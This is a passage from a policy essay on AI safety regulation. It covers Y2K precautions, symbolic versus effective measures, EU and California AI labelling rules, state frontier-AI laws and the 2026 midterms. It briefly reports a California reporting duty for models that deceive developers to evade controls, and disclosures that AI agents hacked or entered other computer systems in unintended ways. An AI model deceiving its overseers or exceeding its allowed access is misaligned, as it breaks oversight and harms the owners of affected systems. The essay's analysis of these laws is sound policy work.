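Defenders of the repairs have several answers. According to the Senate committee, late starters used tools and experience that the US had paid for, did more work in the last two months of 1999 than outsiders realised, and had staff ready to run things by hand. Many turned their computers' clocks back. Thomas adds that the cost of repairing a line of code fell from a dollar or two to a few pennies. If every country had waited, nobody would have developed the cheap tools.

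Quiggin replies that if waiting worked so well for Italy, Australia should have considered it too. He also doubts that shared tools could have helped much if, as the experts had said, engineers needed to check vast numbers of devices one by one. He seems to be right about those devices. Experts had expected 2–3% of embedded chips, the small processors inside machines such as lifts, to fail, but tests in late 1999 pointed to 0.001%.

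An estimate by the market research firm IDC falls between the two sides. Barton reported in the *New Zealand Herald* that IDC thought hype had cost $70 billion worldwide, about 22% of its estimate of total spending. The head of New Zealand's year-2000 commission objected that IDC had relied on countries such as Russia and Vietnam, which depended less on computers.

In *Y2K*, written 25 years after the event, Quiggin agrees that large organisations needed to repair their critical systems and did it well. He objects only to the other work, such as checking whether microwave ovens were compliant. The experience of countries that spent less is good evidence that much of this other work was unnecessary, but not of what would have happened if nobody had repaired the critical systems. No government ever seriously studied the costs and benefits, so we don't know how much of the money went to critical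 repairs and how much to the rest.

### Caution, inaction and safer decisions

Blame produces too much caution when the person who chooses a precaution doesn't pay for it. Quiggin points out that a manager who argued for waiting would have got little thanks for saving money and a great deal of blame if a system had failed. A manager who had every fax machine tested risked nothing, because a quiet New Year would look like success. Quiggin thinks lawsuits made this worse in English-speaking countries, which might explain why they spent so much, though they also shared news and worries with one another. He suggests giving someone the official job of arguing against the consensus, as the Catholic Church did with its "devil's advocate" against proposed saints. (After John Paul II abolished the post in 1983, he created more saints than all his predecessors since the sixteenth century combined.)

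The same fear favours delay, or what Weaver calls passing the buck, when acting would tie an official to the harm but waiting would not. The vaccine makers passed their liability to the government. PBS's *FDA's new expedited drug program raises legal questions and concerns* explains that whoever signs an FDA approval could face an investigation or a lawsuit if the drug proves dangerous. The directors of the agency's drug offices normally sign, after consulting the reviewers. Under the fast-track programme, senior leaders hold a vote that excludes the reviewers. Whatever the reason for the change, a vote makes it harder to hold any one person responsible.

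Officials may also avoid finding out about a risk. Boin, McConnell and 't Hart (2008), in *Governing after crisis*, observe that leaders have less explaining to do when people think nobody could have foreseen a crisis. This gives a regulator of any new technology, including AI, a reason not to ask for written warnings. Quiggin notes that fear of blame can also lead officials to deliberately obscure their decisions.

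Blame improved safety when it fell on people who could still fix the problem. By 1997 most audit firms had told their clients that they might not approve the accounts of a company whose critical systems weren't ready for the year 2000. Directors who had ignored their engineers then started to pay attention. Congress helped in 1998 by limiting the liability of companies that shared information about the problem in good faith. The auditors' demands also caused waste, because some suppliers refused to certify equipment that had never contained a clock and sold their customers replacements.

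## How can a symbolic measure be told from a useful one?

Five questions help to separate a safety measure that reduces risk from one that only looks as if it does.

1. **Which path to harm does the measure block?** Its supporters should be able to describe one, such as a thief copying model weights through an employee's laptop.
2. **Whose behaviour changes, compared with the counterfactual?** A rule that requires companies to do what they already do changes nothing today, though it may stop them from giving it up later.
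3. **Who can detect non-compliance?** If nobody can, only the conscientious will comply.
4. **How easily does harm take another route?**
5. **What does the measure displace?** It may use up money, engineers' time or a legislature's patience.

The answers to the first four questions lead to a rough estimate:

share of harm removed = share of harm covered × rise in compliance × effect where applied × share that does not shift

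Suppose a state makes AI companies check the identity of customers who want help with dangerous biology. All the numbers in this example are invented. The companies covered by the law account for 60% of the expected harm. The law raises the share of them that run checks from 30% to 80%, a rise of 50 percentage points. A check stops a fifth of the people who would have done harm, but half of those people find another route. The law therefore removes 3% of the expected harm (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.03).

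The smallest number offers the most room for improvement. The law would remove 4.2% of the harm if every company complied, but 15% if the checks stopped everyone they should. An official who wants credit may still work on compliance because it is much easier to count.

The last number can be negative. Using Sandler's figures, it would be about −0.4 for airport metal detectors if all the extra attacks of other kinds came from attackers switching methods.

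The estimate is only as accurate as the guesses in it. If all four true values were half as large, the law would remove about 0.2% of the harm. Any measure looks weak when divided into enough steps, so the formula is better for comparing measures than for condemning one. It also leaves out cost and displacement. Removing 3% of a very large harm could be worthwhile if the effort would otherwise have achieved less.

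### The legal duties to label AI content

The European Union and California both require companies to mark AI-generated content, and supporters of these rules have readily claimed credit. The California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* quotes a campaigner who calls the state's law "a landmark victory for digital safety and consumer trust."

The duties in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026. Companies must put a machine-readable mark on the audio, images, video and text that their systems generate. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) notes that systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, and that fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Some content also needs a visible label. The European Commission's *Safer and more transparent AI* (2026) lists deepfakes, which are realistic imitations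 of existing people, places or events, and text on matters of public interest if no human has reviewed it.

The marking requirement has some large exceptions. Marks must be robust and reliable only "as far as this is technically feasible" (the Act, quoted in Jarovsky 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Systems that merely help with standard editing are exempt, and Reed Smith, another law firm, notes that nobody has to mark content generated before 2 August.

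California requires a hidden mark in images, video and audio, but not in text. Under the bill published by CalMatters (2026), the mark must identify the company, the system and the time of creation, and be permanent or "extraordinarily difficult to remove." Companies must also offer a free tool that reads their own marks. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so one lasting a year would cost about $1.8 million.

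An earlier version of the law also required companies to offer users the option of a visible label. Legislators removed this requirement in September 2026, saying that conflicting visible and hidden information damages trust. Their decision counts against the view that politicians always prefer measures people can see. At the same time, they extended the law to systems with fewer than a million monthly users, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026).

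### What labels are likely to achieve

The EU rules have already changed what some companies do. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) describes the industry's earlier efforts as largely voluntary. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that its future Claude models would watermark their text, and said that it and several other large developers were doing this to comply with the Act. The watermark slightly alters Claude's word choices. Readers can't notice it, but software can use it to estimate how likely it is that Claude helped write a text.

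A watermark made of word choices will probably weaken when somebody rewrites the text. It also needs a reasonably long text. Uuk reports that the EU's voluntary code of practice sets a threshold of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, because watermarking can reduce the quality of very short texts. Many scam messages are shorter than this threshold.

Hidden marks also don't help viewers until someone tells them what the marks show. AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025) addresses this by requiring platforms with more than two million monthly users to look for standard marks, tell users about them, and not knowingly remove them, starting in January 2027.

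An inspector can easily check whether a well-known company complies by generating a picture with its system and seeing whether the company's own tool recognises it. Starting from a suspicious picture is much harder, because one without a mark could come from a camera, from a system that breaks the law, or from someone who removed the mark. California's law also gives companies a reason not to check on their licensees, because a company that knows a licensee has disabled the marks must act within 72 hours, but it has no duty to find out.

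Enforcement in Europe is at an early stage. Ropes & Gray warns that national authorities may interpret the duties differently. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reports that Poland's AI office started work only on 28 October, and calls the office the first national enforcement body in the EU. In December, the EU was still drafting common standards for marking and detection.

Even a label that everyone sees may not change what they believe. Uuk cites Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge, who points to evidence that people engage much less with media once they know AI made it. Lower engagement helps if the aim is to slow the spread of fake pictures, but it is little evidence of what people believe. Someone can know that a computer drew a picture of a crowded hospital and still conclude from it that the hospitals are full.

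The value of labels therefore depends heavily on which harm they are meant to prevent. The Commission mentions both misinformation and fraud. The numbers below are again invented and assume the same rise in compliance for both harms.

| | People share a fake picture in good faith | A fraudster imitates a relative's voice by phone |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harm covered | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Rise in compliance | 0.5 | 0.5 |
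| Effect where applied | 0.3 | 0.02 |
| Share that does not shift | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| **Harm removed** | **11%** | **0.1%** |

Labels on AI-generated content seem useful against honest confusion but close to symbolic against determined fraud. People who share a picture in good faith aren't trying to get around the label. A fraudster can switch to a system that leaves no mark, and hardly anyone who gets a call from what sounds like a crying grandson will run it through a verification tool. This difference would remain even if the exact figures changed quite a lot.

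Labels help even less when the harm doesn't depend on deception. A fake nude picture humiliates its victim even if everybody knows it is fake. On 2 December 2026 the EU banned AI systems that make such pictures without consent. According to Jarovsky, the ban can apply to a general system if such pictures are a foreseeable result and the system lacks adequate safeguards. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of turnover, more than double the maximum for missing marks.

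### The case for starting with weak rules

A measure that removes little harm today may still make better measures possible. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) distinguishes substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which limit how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule, while requiring nutrition facts on labels is a process rule. The paper accepts that poor evidence can be a reason to delay a ban, but argues that it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, since these produce the evidence.

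Casper and colleagues base their argument on what companies choose to write down. An engineer who emails a manager about a dangerous fault creates a document that could lose the company a lawsuit, so lawyers commonly advise against such emails. If the law requires companies to record risks, and courts and the public can examine the records, fixing a fault becomes safer for a company than ignoring it. Casper and colleagues list 15 suitable aims, including registration of models, reports of incidents and labels on AI content.

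They also respond to the complaint that these duties are a burden by saying that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already promised to do even the most demanding of them. This is a good answer about the burden, but it weakens the case for the benefits, because a duty changes less when companies would have done the work anyway. They respond to the complaint that light rules lead to heavy ones by saying that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers.

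Labels are among the weaker sources of evidence on the list. They could help researchers count the AI content in circulation, but the count would miss the content whose makers had the most to hide. A regulator would learn far more about what goes wrong from incident reports.

The other arguments for weak rules have some support. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the Commission is recruiting for its AI Office as the office's duties grow. Those staff could later enforce stronger rules. California passed its labelling law in 2024, extended it to platforms and camera makers in 2025, and removed the user threshold in 2026. So a modest rule can grow quickly, at least within its own subject. Nobody can tell from this whether a law on labels makes a law on catastrophic risks more likely.

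Weak rules may also reassure people cheaply, which is how Schneier defends some "security theater." That defence applies when people are more afraid than the risk warrants, but there is no agreement on whether people are too afraid of AI or not afraid enough.

### False assurance and the political moment

Labels on AI-generated pictures can mislead people about pictures without labels. Suppose 20 of every 100 pictures online come from AI, and 4 of those 20 are meant to deceive. The makers of those 4 remove the marks, so labels appear only on the 16 harmless ones. Of the 84 unlabeled pictures, 4 are deceptive, which is nearly 5%, compared with 4% before there were any labels. A viewer who takes a missing label as a sign that a picture is real is now easier to fool. Platforms could reduce this problem with better wording, such as "origin unknown" on unmarked pictures, though people might soon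 stop reading it.

The claim that passing weak rules makes stronger ones harder to pass is harder to test. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the EU went ahead with its labelling duties but postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products. A critic would expect that order, but nothing shows that the labelling duties caused the delay. The package that postponed the high-risk rules also banned fake nudes, so the EU was still willing to pass some new restrictions.

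A weak rule's effect on the chance of passing a stronger one can matter more than its direct effect. Suppose a weak rule removes 3% of the harm, and a stronger one would remove 40% and has a 30% chance of passing. If the weak rule raises that chance to 40%, it adds 4 percentage points of expected harm reduction to its direct 3, for a total of 7. If it lowers the chance to 20%, the total is −1, and the public would have been better off without it. The weak rule breaks even if it lowers the chance by 7.5 points. Supporters can make the stronger rule more likely by including in the weak one a review date, a duty to publish results, or an agency with the power to tighten the rule.

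### How a weak rule can backfire

A weak rule can also reduce safety directly. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a generalist company that builds general-purpose AI and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, such as in hospitals. The regulator first announces a minimum level of safety. The two companies then agree how to divide the revenue, the generalist does some safety work, and the specialist either adds more or drops out.

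In the simplest version, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each company's costs are the square of the safety it adds. If they split the revenue equally, each company's profit is

profit = ½ × final safety − (own safety work)²

With no regulation, each company does 0.25 of safety work, and the product reaches 0.5. Now suppose the regulator holds only the specialist to a minimum level of 0.49. The generalist can then do nothing, knowing that the specialist must make up the difference. The 0.49 minimum comes from Laufer and colleagues' example, while the equal split and the row for 0.38 are additions that follow from their formulas.

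| Minimum safety | Generalist's work | Specialist's work | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49, specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | **0.49** | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.38, specialist only | 0 | 0.38 | **0.38** | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| 0.5 for generalist, 1 for specialist | 0.50 | 0.50 | **1.00** | 0.250 | 0.250 |

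A floor of 0.38 cuts safety by almost a quarter even though the specialist complies fully, so an inspector who measured only compliance would call the rule a success. In this example, floors below 0.375 change nothing, while a floor a little above 0.5 raises safety even if it applies only to the specialist. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak floor on the specialist will reduce safety under any division of revenue that gives both companies a share.

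In the last row, regulating both companies doubles safety and raises both profits. Without a rule, each company does too little because it pays the whole cost of its own work and gets only half the revenue. Each would gain if both did more, but neither can trust the other to keep a promise to do so. A law would make that promise binding, which may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

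These results depend on customers paying more for safer products, costs rising steeply as a company does more, and the regulator enforcing the floor perfectly. They also depend on the specialist being able to make up for any safety work the generalist skips. That may be realistic for a chatbot's medical advice, but a hospital supplier could hardly remove a base model's knowledge of how to make weapons. The economic model also leaves out blame. A generalist that expected to share the blame for a disaster would have another reason to keep working on safety.

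No data yet show this effect in a real AI market. The model is a warning about laws that regulate only the uses of AI. It applies less to laws aimed at frontier developers or to the labelling rules, which put the main duty on the companies that provide the systems.

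## What kinds of AI safety law do legislators pass?

Legislators may find it easier to pass AI laws about harms the public already worries about, as long as the laws cost companies little. In *GPS-BENCH*, Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern in eleven real measures. They scored each one from 0 to 1 for public salience, meaning how much the public worries about the problem, and rated its cost to industry.

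| Measure | Salience | Industry cost | Adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban or disclosure rule for election deepfakes | 0.85 | Low | Yes |
| Ban on non-consensual AI images | 0.85 | Low | Yes |
| Ban on AI voices in robocalls | 0.80 | Low | Yes |
| State law against AI discrimination | 0.55 | Medium | Yes |
| Outright ban on facial recognition | 0.53 | High | No |
| Binding transparency for general-purpose AI | 0.50 | High | Yes |
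| Executive directive on AI safety | 0.50 | Medium | Yes |
| Comprehensive US federal law | 0.50 | High | No |
| Voluntary company commitments | 0.50 | Low | No |
| Licence and liability for frontier models | 0.40 | High | No |
| Binding frontier law under a "pro-innovation" government | 0.40 | High | No |

All three measures that were both salient and cheap passed, while four of the five costly ones failed. Mean salience was 0.68 for the adopted measures and 0.47 for the rest.

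Eleven cases are too few to prove much. If salience and cost made no difference, there would still be a 12% chance that all three salient, cheap measures were among the six that passed. The ratings may also be unreliable. Le and colleagues name no independent coder, so they presumably rated the costs themselves, knowing which measures had passed. They based salience on polls, but the figures they list cover deepfakes, scams, jobs and bias, not catastrophic risk. The test's table counts voluntary commitments as a failure, but another table in the paper gives them an 85% chance of adoption. The test appears in an appendix about an earlier version of the system, and the paper doesn't present it as a current result.

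Le and colleagues also multiply each measure's chance of adoption by a rating of how well it would work. Disclosure of election deepfakes scores 0.58 and a frontier licence scores 0.06, almost entirely because the licence is unlikely to pass. This calculation leaves out the size of the harm each measure addresses. If the harm a licence addresses is more than about nine times as large as the harm from election deepfakes, the licence is the better use of a legislator's effort.

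None of the eleven measures was both salient and expensive, so the table can't show whether salience or cost mattered more. State laws on frontier AI allow a better comparison, because they address much the same risks at very different costs to companies.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced California's SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to publish and follow a safety protocol, be able to shut a model down completely, hire an independent auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. The penalty for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used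 to train the model.

To get the bill through, Wiener accepted amendments in August 2024 that removed a proposed state agency for frontier models, the threat of perjury charges, and most of the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Governor Gavin Newsom still vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

Newsom wrote in his veto message that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", because it covered only the largest models and smaller ones might be just as dangerous. In effect, he was calling the bill partly symbolic. Casper and colleagues quote a passage in which he also asked for rules based on "empirical evidence and science".

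Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law protects whistleblowers and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. It has been in force since January 2026.

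Legislators left the ban on unsafe releases, the shutdown requirement and the annual audit out of SB 53. An earlier draft would have required audits from 2030, but they dropped that requirement.

SB 53's lower cost is a better explanation for Newsom's change of mind than his complaint about large models. Under SB 1047, the maximum penalty for a first violation would have been at least $10 million, though only if there was harm or an imminent threat. His complaint can't explain the change, because SB 53 also covers only the largest models and puts its heaviest duties on the largest companies.

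New advice may also have mattered. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for recommendations. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, 2025), which they delivered that June, favoured transparency and independent verification. Asking for expert advice can help a governor make a better decision, and it also lets him reject a bill without appearing to oppose safety.

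Newsom claimed credit for SB 53. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that in his signing statement he called the law a blueprint for other states and stressed the lack of a comprehensive federal framework. A governor can claim credit more convincingly than one member of a large legislature, because only the governor can sign the bill.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, went through similar bargaining. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul approved the bill that December on condition that legislators accept a negotiated amendment, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

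The final law has no such ban. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. Carnegie Endowment (2026) presents the result as a success for consistency, because New York adopted California's "trust but verify" approach instead of adding a conflicting set of rules. New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, though, and set up an office to oversee the law.

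That office got its first full-time employee in September 2026, less than four months before the law was due to take effect. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reports that Hochul also raised the possibility of requiring an AI "kill switch". The kill switch is more newsworthy, but the usefulness of the incident reports will depend much more on whether the office has people who can understand them. In November, the state attorney general announced a separate unit to enforce the law, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports.

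Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups SB 315 with the California and New York laws because all three rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

| | SB 1047 (California) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
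|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Vetoed, September 2024 | Signed, September 2025 | Signed, December 2025 | Signed, July 2026 |
| In force from | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Published safety rules | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Normal deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | – |
| Annual independent audit | Yes | No | No | From 2028 |

Legislators can announce the audits and claim credit for them well before the audits start. But a delay is also reasonable, because few organisations have experience auditing frontier developers.

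### What the new duties can achieve

The five questions for telling a useful measure from a symbolic one give different answers for frameworks, incident reports and audits.

A published framework is meant to stop a developer from skipping safety tests, or ignoring their results, when it is rushing to release a model. Several leading developers had published frameworks before any law required it, so for them the legal requirement mainly makes a framework harder to abandon. AEI argues that requiring transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

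Under SB 53, a developer breaks the law if it doesn't follow its own framework. Outsiders would seldom notice a violation, so enforcement probably depends on employees reporting it. This makes the whistleblower protections more important than they look. A developer can also protect itself by writing a vague framework that is hard to break.

The fines add little pressure. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. That is about $1 million every 16 minutes. A lawsuit that damaged the company's reputation with customers could cost it far more than the fines.

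Incident reports could help prevent the same failure from happening again, but they cover only what the law defines as an incident. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains that theft of model weights is a critical safety incident in New York if it results in death or bodily injury. A theft that had not yet hurt anyone would not meet that part of the definition, so most near misses seem to fall outside the duty to report. California does require a report when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

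The reports are exempt from New York's public records law, so voters won't see them. The exemption may make companies more candid, but it could also cause other states to miss a warning. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests sending the reports to other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use.

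Le and colleagues make the more basic objection that a regulator who learns of a danger through an incident report may have no power to order a pause. They go too far in saying that even an instant report would change nothing without that power. A regulator could still warn other developers or sue, and legislators could use the reports to write a better law. But none of these steps would necessarily stop the company from running the system.

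An annual audit is the best of the three at detecting non-compliance, since an auditor can look at test records that the public never sees. But an audit against a vague framework reveals little about what the company did. A company may also look for a lenient auditor, or spend its safety team's time preparing paperwork.

### The EU's heavier duties

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires more of developers. Providers of general-purpose models must document them, give information to businesses that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models have extra duties, and the Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York.

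Providers of these models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, but not these duties.

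The maximum fine for a large company is 3% of worldwide turnover, the same as under the EU's labelling rules. If Anthropic's revenue for all of 2026 were twice its first-half revenue, its maximum fine would be nearly $1 billion, almost a thousand times the maximum for one violation in California.

The cybersecurity duty requires work that voters don't see, so its passage is evidence against the theory that politicians choose only visible measures. It may have passed because the officials who draft EU laws don't stand for election, although elected politicians still have to approve the laws. It may also have passed because most of the companies affected are American. In late 2023, France and Germany, which both had young AI companies of their own, joined Italy in resisting binding rules for general-purpose models. This resistance suggests that politicians regulate more readily when the cost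 falls on foreign companies.

### Credit, blame and the rival explanations

California and New York both dropped the parts of their bills that threatened companies most. A ban on unsafe releases is easy to announce and easy for voters to understand, so a politician who wanted only credit should have fought to keep it. Both states kept confidential incident reports, which voters can't read. These choices seem to reflect lobbying more than a preference for visible measures.

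The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* describes SB 53 as the end of a years-long lobbying battle. But companies disagreed about the bill, and Anthropic endorsed it before Governor Newsom signed it. Lobbying can also work through fear of blame, as when a company warns that it may leave the state and the governor expects voters to blame him if it does.

Fear of losing investment would explain why the most cautious decisions came from California, where most leading US developers are based, and why Illinois could require audits. A company's departure would be far more visible than any catastrophe that a stronger law prevented. But one state's audit requirement is weak evidence, and Illinois also acted later, when legislators could copy other states' laws and had seen more of what AI could do.

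Partisanship explains less. In California, Democrats wrote SB 1047, Democrats in Congress opposed it and a Democratic governor vetoed it. In Michigan, Republican Sarah Lightner introduced a similar transparency bill. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated every member of Congress from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster) and found that the parties' averages were close on safety and regulation. They were far apart only on data centres, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. The divide between Washington and the states is clearer. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that the federal government has actively opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI.

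Real uncertainty is hard to distinguish from an excuse. Casper and colleagues compare a letter against SB 1047 from Representative Zoe Lofgren and others with statements by opponents of action on tobacco in 1965 and climate change in 1990. All of them said the evidence was too weak. The striking resemblance doesn't reveal anyone's motive, because an honest sceptic would say the same thing. A better test is whether sceptics support measures that would produce the missing evidence. Newsom did when he commissioned the expert report and then signed a disclosure law, so his uncertainty may well have been sincere.

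Legislators may also choose simple duties because they don't understand the technology well enough to write better ones. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff studied how state legislators approached AI before it had become a settled partisan issue. They emailed 7,355 legislators in December 2021, and 129 offices in 44 states completed the survey. They also examined how AI laws passed in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois.

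Regulation had broad support in both parties, but cooperation became harder as legislators moved from mild measures to stronger ones. Legislators deferred to experts they saw as nonpartisan, especially academics, which suggests that outside advice can partly make up for their own limited expertise. Jacobson and colleagues also describe "subsystem shopping", in which supporters of a bill attach it to whichever policy area will cause the least conflict. For example, a rule about algorithms in insurance might pass more easily as insurance policy than as a new law about racial discrimination.

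The study has serious limits as evidence about frontier AI. Only about 2% of the legislators responded, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI. The survey took place before ChatGPT existed. The case studies covered only bills that became law, so they can't show how successful bills differed from failed ones.

These explanations can all be partly true, but they make some different predictions.

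| Explanation | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Credit and blame | Visible clauses survive more often than hidden ones that cost companies the same |
| Lobbying | Clauses disappear soon after companies object, even if voters and independent experts support them |
| Fear of losing investment | States with few AI companies pass stricter laws |
| Partisanship | Party predicts votes even among legislators from similar districts |
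| Real uncertainty | Sceptics support measures that produce evidence, and change their votes when it arrives |
| Limited expertise | Legislatures with more technical staff write more precise duties |

Researchers could test whether visibility affects which clauses survive by collecting every draft of these bills and asking coders to rate each clause for cost and visibility. The coders should not know which clauses survived, a precaution Le and colleagues don't seem to have taken. Even then, the clauses would not be independent, since one governor can demand the removal of several at once. Private messages between governors' offices and companies would help more, if a court or a records request ever made them public.

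### Did AI safety win votes in 2026?

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in the November 2026 midterm elections. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) calls AI a newly prominent issue on which candidates of both parties campaigned. They talked about job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. These are salient harms of the kind that did well in the eleven-measure test, whereas the frontier laws address catastrophic risk.

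Polls disagree about how much AI mattered, mainly because their questions differed. Voters can also care about AI without choosing a candidate because of it. In a New York Times/Siena poll that let people name any issue, less than 0.5% named AI or data centres as the most important for their vote, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford. In another poll, cited by Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #85*, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, though more people chose the cost of living and government corruption.

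Voters did choose based on AI when it was on the ballot. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reports that the side opposing data centre development won 40 of 41 local ballot measures. But a data centre is a large building in a particular town, and its neighbours can blame it for their electricity bills, so a vote against one is weak evidence of whether people would reward a senator for better protection of model weights.

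Campaign groups still had reason to present the election results as a victory for their cause. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that AI-focused super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, spent $72.3 million. Groups favouring AI safety or tougher rules for the industry spent $44.4 million of this, and pro-industry groups spent $27.9 million. Two of the pro-regulation groups opposed eleven candidates, all of whom lost. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) quotes Public First, a pro-regulation group, calling the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's efforts against regulation.

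The eleven defeats are weaker evidence than they sound. If each candidate already had a 90% chance of losing in such a good Democratic year, all eleven would lose 31% of the time without any help from the groups. The groups could also pick opponents who were already in trouble. Newsweek's finding that 13 of 15 defeated House Republicans were AI boosters is similarly hard to interpret without knowing how many of the Republicans who kept their seats were boosters too.

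Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concludes that AI did not determine how most people voted, except in some local races and ballot measures. He still expects Congress to pass a strong law on frontier AI in early 2027, with mandatory testing and government approval of the most powerful models. He expects this because Democrats will have large majorities and members of Congress will be less afraid of the industry's campaign money. The law would still need President Trump's signature.

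A belief about what wins elections can change policy even if it is wrong. If members of Congress think the industry's opponents won, they may vote for strict rules that few voters asked for. State legislators seem to have misjudged voters too, by underestimating the demand for disaster preparedness. WilmerHale expects the new Congress to begin with hearings, document requests and subpoenas. Hearings let members easily take a position on camera, but the documents Congress demands could also show how companies test their models before release.

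## How do governments and regulators handle credit and blame for AI?

Governments have often claimed credit for AI safety by hosting meetings where participants sign joint statements. Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and others followed in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The Bletchley Declaration had 28 signatories and focused heavily on safety, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology.

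Hosting a summit makes it easier for a government to claim credit on a large issue, because everyone can see who the host is. It is an inference that governments host summits partly for this reason. The stated aim at Bletchley was a shared understanding of the risks, and a host could want that as well as the credit.

At the 2024 Seoul summit, 16 companies agreed in the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, so outsiders could check which of them had done it. At the 2025 Paris summit, the US and Britain declined to sign the declaration. British officials said it lacked practical clarity on global governance. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) treats Vice President Vance's remarks in Paris as a sign that the US might move away from joint action by many countries.

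At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, 86 countries, including the US and China, endorsed a declaration that contained no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). At the same summit, the US president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, argued for rejecting global governance, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The US could easily do both because the declaration didn't commit it to anything.

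The rise from 28 signatories at Bletchley to 86 is poor evidence of growing agreement about safety, because Britain had kept the Bletchley guest list short and the later text required little of its signatories. The better argument for summits is that they give governments a deadline for having something to announce. Britain and the US both announced government testing institutes around the time of Bletchley, and most of the institutes' work is out of public view.

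### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, though later White House statements name SpaceX instead of xAI. "Super intelligence" here means AI. According to *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, an executive order of the same day told federal agencies to use the new term but did not change the legal definition.

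The one-page Accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". It calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that the companies also agreed to stop their systems from hacking or entering other computer systems in unintended ways. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that their AI agents had done this.

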